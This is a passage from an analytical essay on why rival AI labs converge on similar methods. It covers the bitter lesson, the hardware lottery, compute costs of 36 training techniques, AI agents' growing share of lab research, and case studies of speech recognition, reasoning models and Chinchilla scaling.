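Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that human text can be a useful starting point even if later systems do without it. He borrows a comparison with fossil fuels, which will run out but got industry from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo started from human games and was better than any human player, although AlphaZero, which used none, was better still. Reinforcement learning could not have produced a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad without human text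 to start from. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, makes the related point that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that learning everything from scratch would be a bit like rerunning evolution.

Part of the disagreement is about whose knowledge counts. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that Sutton warns against the knowledge researchers build into a system, which doesn't cover the knowledge in training data. In chess or Go, a program can generate as many games as its owner can pay for. But people have to write text, and more text written by a model doesn't help much if the model got its knowledge from people. On this view, scaling up language models has made AI more dependent on human knowledge.

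Patel seems to have the better argument about how to get started, but Sutton may still be right about what comes later. They agree that today's models owe their abilities to human text as well as to compute, and this is the important point for convergence. Rivals may therefore end up with similar models partly because they train on the same public text. That similarity would shrink if Sutton's approach won. Javed expects even copies of a single design to learn different things, because each would have different experiences.

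Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

### The hardware lottery

The type of compute a laboratory has matters as well as the amount. A chip is much better at some operations than at others, so the same chip can run one idea quickly and another too slowly to be practical. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) introduced the title term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

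Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Training one means multiplying large tables of numbers, and an ordinary processor fetches those numbers from memory through a single channel, so it is idle much of the time. Parallel machines existed in the 1980s, but according to Hooker most of them were designed for logic programs and suited neural networks badly. AI's standard programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also made for logic. Neural networks began to win only with GPUs. Hooker mentions a Google network from 2012 that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, other researchers did the same with a few GPUs.

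Hooker overstates the case by writing that it wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, since LeCun's group did so in 1989. But Hooker's explanation is clearly right for large networks.

An invented example shows how a chip can reverse the ranking of two ideas. Method A runs at 40% of a chip's top speed. Method B needs only a third as many operations, but they suit the chip badly and run at 4% of its top speed. B is three times as efficient when counted in FLOP but takes 3.3 times as long to run, so most researchers would choose A. Suitability for the hardware probably also contributed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In training, a Transformer can process all the word fragments of a passage at the same time, which keeps a GPU busy, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

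Hooker's example from recent research is capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects from different angles better than convolutional networks. Two Google researchers reported in 2019 that capsule networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. That doesn't show that capsule networks would have outperformed convolutional ones on other hardware. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different chips, which makes the theory difficult to test.

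Chip economics tend to favor the kinds of networks that are already popular. In 2020, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it paid off only if people kept using it for the same purpose for more than three years. Chip companies therefore design for the networks their customers already run. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that tuning chips for Transformers could lead to the neglect of text diffusion, a different approach in which a model gradually refines a whole passage. Researchers also have some influence over which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them.

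The hardware lottery supports convergence better than the bitter lesson does. Developers who buy similar chips will find the same ideas workable, whether or not those ideas are the best ones, because many others don't work well on those chips. This partly defends the second premise, since even if many general methods exist, few may run fast on a given chip. It also means that a secret method designed for common chips is easier for a rival to find or use than one that depends on unusual hardware.

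One way to test this is to compare developers whose chips favour different operations. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, while many of its rivals use Nvidia's GPUs, and they have all settled on Transformers. But this is a weak test, because both kinds of chip are built to multiply large tables of numbers, and capsule networks ran badly on both. The hardware for the two chess programs differs more. Leela's developers wrote it for GPUs, and it uses a large network to evaluate relatively few positions. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, including those in phones, and uses a small network to evaluate many more. Each team could read the other's code, but they still kept different designs.

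## How much compute does it take to find a new idea?

Laboratories with the same chips can run the same ideas, but somebody has to find each idea first, and finding it may take far less compute than using it. If finding an idea takes little compute, a shortage of compute can't explain why nobody found it sooner, and a rival with little compute could find it too.

### The compute behind 36 techniques

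Meta and DeepSeek have described in unusual detail how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) draws on these accounts to list 36 techniques that the two companies used in pretraining, the main stage of training. For each technique, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it.

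The examples below show the range. The last column gives the time the same work would take on eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. H100s were a common choice for training in 2023 and 2024.

| Technique | Year | Compute in the founding paper (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
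| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way for a Transformer to look back at earlier text | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
| Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between weights and text | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 380 days |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 430 days |
| Training a model to predict several word fragments at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

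The Transformer's inventors did all their experiments on one machine with eight GPUs. They used about 80 times as much compute as AlexNet's training run had five years earlier, but many university groups could probably have used that much in 2017. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million times as much compute as the Transformer's inventors used.

Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no compute to test. Most of the nine spread the same calculation over many chips more efficiently. Because the result is mathematically identical, a few training steps are enough to check it. However, some of these tests needed many chips for a short time. The ZeRO test used hardware equal to about 50 H100s, and another used nearly ten times that.

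Barnett also calculated that a legal cap on compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the techniques. A cap of eight H100s per developer would also have ruled out about half.

This is good evidence against the claim that compute decides when people discover things, at least for the older techniques. Barnett's full list credits seven of the 36 techniques to academic groups, including byte-pair encoding, FlashAttention and the AdamW optimiser. All 36 founding papers together used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 5% of what Meta used to train the largest version of Llama 3.

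The figure of one half doesn't show how steeply compute use rose over time. If we leave out the nine techniques that needed almost no compute, the compute behind each new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so spending per technique also nearly doubled each year. About three quarters of the techniques from before 2024 used less than the roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP it took to train GPT-2. None of the eight from 2024 did, and a typical one used 60 times as much as GPT-2.

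We can't check those eight against the cap of eight H100s, because the list has no hardware figures for any of them. A typical one would have taken eight H100s more than a year, running at 40% of their top speed.

But the compute researchers used is a poor guide to how much they needed. Five of the eight techniques from 2024 came from DeepSeek, and a company about to pay for a large training run has good reason to test an idea thoroughly first. Barnett expects that researchers under a compute cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

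The compute needed for a new technique has also grown more slowly than the largest training runs, which have grown roughly 5-fold a year. As a fraction of those runs, it has about halved each year. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical technique will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than training a frontier model took in 2025.

### What the founding papers leave out

A paper that introduces a successful technique rarely reports the failures that came before it. Suppose one idea in 20 works and each takes 10²⁰ FLOP to test. The published paper will report 10²⁰ FLOP, but finding the idea took 2 × 10²¹. gwern's explanation for why deep learning arrived late depends on this unreported compute. Barnett acknowledges the omission and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how large it is.

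Barnett counts only the paper that introduced a technique, not the work it built on. DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, for example, goes back to an idea from 1991, which Google researchers applied to large language networks in 2017. The list also omits secret techniques at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. These omissions could easily matter more for secrecy than anything on the list, since every technique on it is public.

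The most important objection is that a developer can't tell from a first demonstration whether to risk a large training run on the idea. Chinchilla's rule is the clearest case, because the equations of Gundlach and colleagues imply that an experiment using little compute could not have distinguished it from the mistaken rule it replaced.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the usual procedure in a 2025 interview. Researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the ones that work at medium scale, and take those that still work into larger experiments. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas at 10¹⁹ FLOP each, then the best 50 at 10²¹, and then the best five at 10²³. The search takes 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 1,000 small tests account for less than 2% of it. A rival with a tenth of the compute could run every small test and 46 of the medium ones but not even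 one of the large ones, so it would know about all the good ideas but have to guess which ones work at large scale.

Barnett infers that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for experiments like those on the list. That seems right for first demonstrations, but it is much less clear for the last stage of such a search.

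### Advances that depend on compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided techniques into compute-independent advances, which give a similar gain at every scale, and compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimated that two advances they class as compute-dependent, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, gave compute-equivalent gains of 20 to 50 times and 7 to 11 times, respectively. Compute-independent advances, such as rotary encoding, gave gains of about 1.7 times.

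Henry Josephson, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a guest post about it for Epoch AI that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99% of the total gain. (On a logarithmic scale, the paper's estimates imply 86% to 89%, close to the share Gundlach's team found by a different method.) Josephson therefore thinks laboratories with a lot of compute have a large advantage in research, because they can test the ideas that matter most.

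The Transformer doesn't fit this conclusion very well. Sanderson and colleagues took their estimate of its gain from the paper that introduced it. In that paper, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP matched or beat an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at translation. So its advantage was already about 23-fold in an experiment that eight H100s could repeat in under 20 minutes. An idea's value can grow with scale and still be obvious in a small experiment, if somebody runs the right one. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may often discover compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

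They also ran their own experiments on two small language models and measured how much compute each change saved. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
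| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model is in use) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some of the earlier text) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first three as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. The last two did improve with size, as expected. But the combined gain from the first three fell by nearly half when the network roughly doubled in size. By the paper's own definition, they look compute-dependent too, but in the opposite direction.

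The experiments are weak evidence either way. The larger network is only slightly more than twice the size of the smaller one, and both are thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while a full run of the standard model takes about 600,000. Mixture-of-experts, one of the main examples, was too demanding to include. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as the method it replaces but moves less data, so its apparent gain of 1.06 is probably noise.

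The gain of 0.96 reported for sparse attention in the larger network also looks wrong. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 there, clearly better than the unmodified network's 3.54, so by the paper's definition the gain should be above 1. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful in the smaller network to helpful in the larger one, and the result supports the theory better than Sanderson and colleagues report.

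Josephson discusses a more general objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could become. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down even though fewer developers can now afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is far more than an independent researcher can get and enough to reveal many of the ideas that depend on scale.

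That reply is reasonable, and it means a laboratory's advantage depends on how many medium-sized runs it can do rather than on the size of its biggest run. Sanderson and colleagues add that even though anyone could test the compute-independent ideas, a rich laboratory may also find more of them because it can search through more candidates.

### Where laboratories spend their compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute the year before, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiment compute (compute used to try out ideas) and unreleased models, rather than the final training runs of released models.

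The founding papers on Barnett's list together used a few percent of the compute of one large training run, while OpenAI seems to have spent more on experiments than on all its final runs combined. Failed trials, repeated checks and tests at larger scale presumably account for most of the difference. So a laboratory's search for ideas takes a lot of compute, even though most of the individual ideas would have taken little to find if researchers had known what to look for.

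OpenAI's experience in August 2026 also suggests that experiment compute is scarce. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), it put new security restrictions on a model called Astra on August 7. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, since more of the chips would have stood idle if they had been short of ideas.

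OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. Both its available compute and its researchers' use of AI agents had grown, so it is hard to tell which was responsible.

### Compute that does the research

Until recently, laboratories used compute to test ideas and hired people to think of them, write the code and interpret the results. In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, began to do a substantial part of the people's work. Agents run on chips, so a laboratory can now use compute for this labour too.

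The amounts are already large. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. OpenAI published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. That increase fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 a year per researcher, although running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price.

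Running time doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do. OpenAI estimates that, without human intervention, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so better models probably account for only part of these increases.

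The results also depend heavily on the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under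 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work fully on its own.

A model's rating of its own contribution, produced by the company that built it, is weak evidence for the exact percentage. But the rise from under 1% is so large that errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain all of it.

Agents have so far contributed more to carrying out ideas than to having them. In OpenAI's September report, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgment. The researchers said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about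 pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has tested judgment more directly by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### How much faster does research go?

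The supply of experiments limits how much extra research labour can speed up progress, and people disagree about how strict that limit is. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. The post's own guess is that making researchers 5 times as fast would be enough.

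A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose compute stays the same and the pace of progress grows as a power *s* of research labour *L*:

pace = L^s

If it takes a 40-fold increase in labour to double the pace of progress, *s* is about 0.19, and a fourfold increase in labour raises the pace by only 30%. If it takes a fivefold increase, *s* is about 0.43, and a fourfold increase raises the pace by 80%. The lower *s* is, the more tightly compute for experiments limits research.

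The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This result fits the higher value of *s* somewhat better. But it did not come from a controlled experiment, and progress may be easier to speed up on clearly defined tasks than on others.

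OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Suppose, for example, that a project takes three weeks of human work and one week of running experiments. A rival with a tenth of the chips needs ten weeks for the same experiments, so it takes 13 weeks instead of four, or 3.25 times as long. Now suppose that AI agents make the human work ten times faster at both laboratories. The leader finishes in 1.3 weeks and the rival in 10.3, about eight times as long, so the difference in compute matters much more than before.

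The example probably understates the leader's advantage, because agents use chips too, and the rival has fewer to spare for them. But a small group can buy research labour from the leaders. As long as the best agents are for sale, $2,400 a day buys as much of this labour as OpenAI's median researcher used in October.

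## Do rivals with similar compute reach the same result together?

Laboratories that can all pay for the experiments an idea needs won't necessarily succeed at the same time, but they seem to have done so in two well-known episodes. Speech recognition groups switched to deep networks at nearly the same time, between 2009 and 2012, and several laboratories released reasoning models within months of each other from late 2024. In a third case, two companies may have known a result before the laboratory that gets credit for it published it.

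### Speech recognition

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that deep networks had beaten the standard method on five large speech recognition tasks. The eleven researchers who wrote it came from four groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

A speech recogniser of the time had two main parts. A hidden Markov model represented which sounds could follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well each short slice of the recording matched each possible sound. The four groups kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network. Toronto did this on TIMIT, a standard collection of about three hours of speech, and the companies used larger collections.

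| Group | Task | Hours of training speech | Errors, older method | Errors, deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| IBM | Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Google | Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Google | YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |

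The Bing figures measure how many sentences contain any mistake, and the others measure how many words are wrong. Google's older Voice Input system was also trained on far more speech than the network was. On Switchboard, the older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech and several extra processing steps to match the network trained on 309 hours.

The gains don't rise consistently with the amount of speech, probably in part because some of the older systems were better than others. But Li Deng (2015) recalls in *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* that at Microsoft the network's advantage grew steadily with the amount of speech, from TIMIT to voice search to Switchboard.

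There is a good case that a shared trigger led rivals to the same result. Deng, who worked at Microsoft, points to Nvidia's CUDA, which made training fast enough for large speech collections, and to the availability of labelled speech. With government support since the 1980s, speech researchers had gathered more labelled training data than researchers in any other discipline. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes the new systems as quite similar to much older neural network approaches, but with more computing power.

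One of Microsoft's experiments suggests that the idea was workable before anyone tried deep networks. A network with a single hidden layer, the kind people had used in the 1990s, had an error rate of 25.7% on Switchboard when it received 11 slices of sound at a time, compared with 27.4% for the older method. Using seven hidden layers lowered the error rate to 19.6%, and refinements lowered it to 18.5%.

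But the four groups did not reach the result independently. According to the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*, a lecture by Hinton gave the student Abdel-rahman Mohamed the idea to use deep networks for speech. Ordinary computers were too slow, so he teamed up with George Dahl, who had worked out how to train networks on gaming graphics cards. They presented their TIMIT results at a workshop in 2009, and Microsoft invited both to intern the following year. Another Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly, worked with Google to build the method into its system, and Mohamed also worked with IBM.

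(Students weren't the only link. Patrick Nguyen, who wrote the paper on Google's system with Jaitly and two others, had been at Microsoft until 2010.)

The networks also show the connection. Google's network and Microsoft's network for voice search were both loosely based on one of the networks for TIMIT. Microsoft then used the same training recipe unchanged on Switchboard, and IBM prepared its network in a similar way. Li Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, write that the first successful systems "all used minor variations of the same successful recipe", which relied on many intuitive guesses.

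One of these guesses was layer-by-layer training on unlabelled examples. With enough labelled speech and carefully chosen starting weights, this step turned out to be as unnecessary for speech as it was for handwritten digits. Three companies working alone would have had less reason to all use the same unnecessary step, but it was fashionable at the time, so a separate team might well have picked it up elsewhere.

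Before the students arrived, Microsoft already had its own method, a detailed model of how speech sounds change over time, and Toronto's network beat it only slightly on TIMIT. At about the same time, a team at IBM matched Toronto's improvement on TIMIT by refining the older method. So at least two companies with plenty of money and data were getting good results in other ways, and had less reason to look for a method like Toronto's.

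Toronto surely had the least computing power of the four, yet it came first. Large clusters of ordinary machines suited the older method well but helped little in training deep networks. A graphics card worked better, so the hardware that mattered was something almost anyone could buy.

Diffusion fits this case best. The shared trigger was necessary, since the students would have had nothing useful to pass on without fast chips and labelled speech. But it doesn't explain why these groups succeeded when they did. Google and IBM might have found the method by themselves a year or two later. Li Deng recalls that by 2009 the industry was looking for new solutions because its more principled models had been disappointing.

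### Reasoning models

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the project behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, then called Q-star, had existed since at least November 2023. OpenAI released the model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), in its reference list, dates Kimi k1.5, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, to the same month.

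So OpenAI had the approach for at least ten months before it released anything, and two rivals published comparable work within about four months of the release. Rivals had only a little information before the release, from news reports about Q-star in November 2023.

By then, the ingredients had become available to everyone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a strong base model, hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute. A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Guo, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024.

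The base model has to be strong because of how the training works. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. (There is also a small complication, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.) The program then scores each answer against the other 15:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

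Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, before this training began. If it had the same chance on every training question, all 16 answers to a question would be wrong only 7% of the time. With a success rate of 1%, this would happen 85% of the time, and most of the compute would be wasted. After training on about 5.3 million answers, the model solved 77.9% of the AIME problems.

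The questions were not hard to find. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems with definite answers and 17,000 programming contest problems, among others. It left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. Public contest websites had thousands of programming problems but not the hidden tests used to mark solutions, so for part of the work DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated new tests.

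Any capable laboratory could have built a reasoning model with these ingredients, and several laboratories had them at roughly the same time, which supports the idea of a shared trigger. The time each laboratory took after it had a strong base model fits that idea less well. Shlegeris writes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, so pretraining ended around August 2022. OpenAI therefore had a strong base model for over a year before the first reports of Q-star, whereas DeepSeek released R1 only a month after V3. One would expect this difference if DeepSeek already knew what to do with its base model and OpenAI first had to find out.

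When it announced o1, OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to reason. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and the details of the training, but rivals still learned what kind of method worked and that it was worth using a lot of compute on.

However, DeepSeek had already published its training algorithm, GRPO, in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. In November 2024, about ten weeks after o1's release, it showed a preview of a smaller reasoning model. Ten weeks is very little time for a project that starts from nothing, so o1 probably led DeepSeek to expand work it had already begun.

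Some of the knowledge may also have reached DeepSeek through OpenAI's products. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add these on purpose. V3 could have learned some reasoning patterns from them. But o1 had been out for only three months when DeepSeek released V3, and it hid its full reasoning, so most of the answers presumably came from OpenAI's earlier models and helped more with the base model than with the new method.

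#### Did the followers need as much compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and o1 roughly 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 estimate is speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. But even if the o1 estimate is several times too high, R1 probably took less compute than o1.

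Google and Anthropic had more compute than DeepSeek but did not release reasoning models sooner. Google released its first in December 2024 and Anthropic in February 2025. If compute decided the order, Anthropic would have come before DeepSeek.

There may still be a minimum model size for reinforcement learning to work well. Guo and colleagues ran it directly on a model with 32 billion weights, and the result was clearly worse than when they trained the same model on R1's answers. The version trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, not far behind R1's own 79.8%. This suggests that the smaller model could learn good ways of reasoning from examples but had trouble discovering them by itself.

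That is some evidence for a scale threshold, though not very clean. A model that learns from R1's answers benefits from all the compute that went into R1, so it should do better even without a threshold. To find a threshold, DeepSeek would have had to run the same reinforcement learning on models of many sizes. R1 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word fragment, only slightly more than the smaller model uses. If a threshold separates the two, it must depend on the total number of weights or on the pretraining.

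Reinforcement learning was also workable in a model with 32 billion weights. In March 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of that size, and credited "the power of reinforcement learning" for it. Forethought notes that several studies found small models level off far lower than large ones, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

So the usual claim that laboratories with *similar* resources reach the same result at about the same time seems too strict. A laboratory needs a good enough base model and enough compute to train it further. Beyond that, what it knows and what it chooses to work on seem to matter more than whether its budget matches the leader's.

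### Success as a signal

Epoch AI compares the rush of reasoning models to the four-minute mile, which runners supposedly found easier once one of them had done it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that an idea can work at all, and that each serious attempt has a 20% chance of success if it can. After five failed attempts, the chance that the idea can work has fallen to about 8%, so a sixth attempt has only a 1.5% chance of success, and most managers would stop. If a rival then announces that the idea works, the sixth attempt's chance of success rises to 20%, about 13 times as high, even though the laboratory has learned nothing about how the rival did it.

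An announcement is therefore most useful to people who have tried and given up, because they have the tools and some experience but lacked a reason to continue.

Rivals find a result more convincing when the demonstration is larger. Dahl remembers that many people at the 2009 workshop were excited about the TIMIT results, but that there was also "a lot of healthy skeptical concern" about harder tasks. That concern was reasonable, because improvements on TIMIT had often failed to carry over to larger tasks. Microsoft was interested enough to invite the two students. Li Deng recalls that soon after Microsoft reported results on larger collections, all the major speech groups published similar findings. So imitation played a part in speech recognition too, since Microsoft's success showed the other groups that the method was worth the effort.

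Another of Epoch AI's examples is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. The team had far fewer resources than DeepMind, and it knew that the problem was solvable and roughly what sort of solution to look for.

Followers still have to do their own work after they see a signal. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a new method would need to train a model with it. That might take three months, during which the leader would make further progress. In practice, followers also have to find out which details matter. Watching the leaders hasn't spared the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI from running experiments, which still use much more of their compute than their final training runs do.

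Companies announce their successes but seldom their failures. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. A rival could not have learned that from a product launch, and several companies may have spent money discovering it separately. Secrecy about failures may therefore delay rivals even when secrecy about a success does not.

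### Who knew Chinchilla's rule?

According to a post by Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about Chinchilla scaling before DeepMind published it in 2022. Shlegeris is well informed and often talks to staff at these companies, but this is one person's account, and the post gives no names, dates or documents to support it.

If true, this may be the best example of a shared trigger among the three cases. The error in Kaplan's rule shows up only in large training runs. All three companies were training large models at the time, so each could have noticed that its networks were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

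But the three may not have found it separately. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Kaplan, came from OpenAI and could have brought early doubts about the rule with them. The result could also have spread through rumours. Shlegeris writes that some AI companies are pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors and that friends at one company often pass on gossip about another.

"Knew" is also ambiguous here. Someone who suspected that models needed more text had only part of the result, because DeepMind's paper gave a rule for how much more. A company that knew the rule should have trained smaller networks on more text, so the sizes of the models OpenAI and Anthropic trained before the paper appeared could help show whether they knew it. The companies haven't published enough about those models for outsiders to check.

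The account does show why publication dates are poor evidence of who discovered what. Someone relying on published papers would count one discoverer of Chinchilla's rule, when there may have been three. Merton suspected the same of many scientific discoveries that appear to have a single discoverer. But Shlegeris believes that relatively little has been widely known across the leading companies without also being public, so cases like this may be rare.

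Rivals do not seem to have arrived at reasoning models together. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about the approach. If this hearsay is true, OpenAI's staff overestimated how quickly a workable idea occurs to everyone. Their rivals had strong models and plenty of chips, and rewarding correct answers was not an unusual idea.

### What the timing can and cannot show

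A group that had the same resources but had heard nothing about the method would help show whether a shared trigger is enough. The speech recognition case has no such group, because Toronto's students worked with all three companies. It shows that the method spread through people, but not how long the companies would have taken to reach it without the students.

The ten months before o1 come closer to a test of this question. Google and Anthropic had the compute and the base models, but neither released a reasoning model until OpenAI had. They may not have tried the idea, may have tried it and failed, or may have had it working and kept it secret. If OpenAI's staff were mistaken about what rivals knew, it is less likely that rivals had it working in secret, at least for the companies the staff had in mind.

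These are also cases that people remember because several groups published close together. If one laboratory used an idea for five years while its rivals missed it, outsiders might never find out. The three cases therefore can't show how often rivals with similar compute reach the same result.

Knowing when Moonshot began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning would largely settle whether it developed Kimi k1.5 independently or imitated o1. If the work began in the spring of 2024, o1 can at most have sped it up, and Kimi k1.5 would count as a nearly independent discovery. If it began in October 2024, imitation would be the better explanation.

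## How well does compute explain who is ahead?

The episodes in speech recognition and reasoning models involve only a handful of groups, but statistics can cover far more cases. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and tried to separate the effect of compute on test scores from the effect of developers' methods. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, though some of the measurements behind that figure are unreliable.

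### Splitting a score into four parts

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. Since no score can exceed 100%, extra compute can't keep adding the same number of percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore used the odds of a right answer. If *y* is the share of correct answers, the odds are *y* / (1 − *y*), and their equation predicts the logarithm of the odds:

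ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

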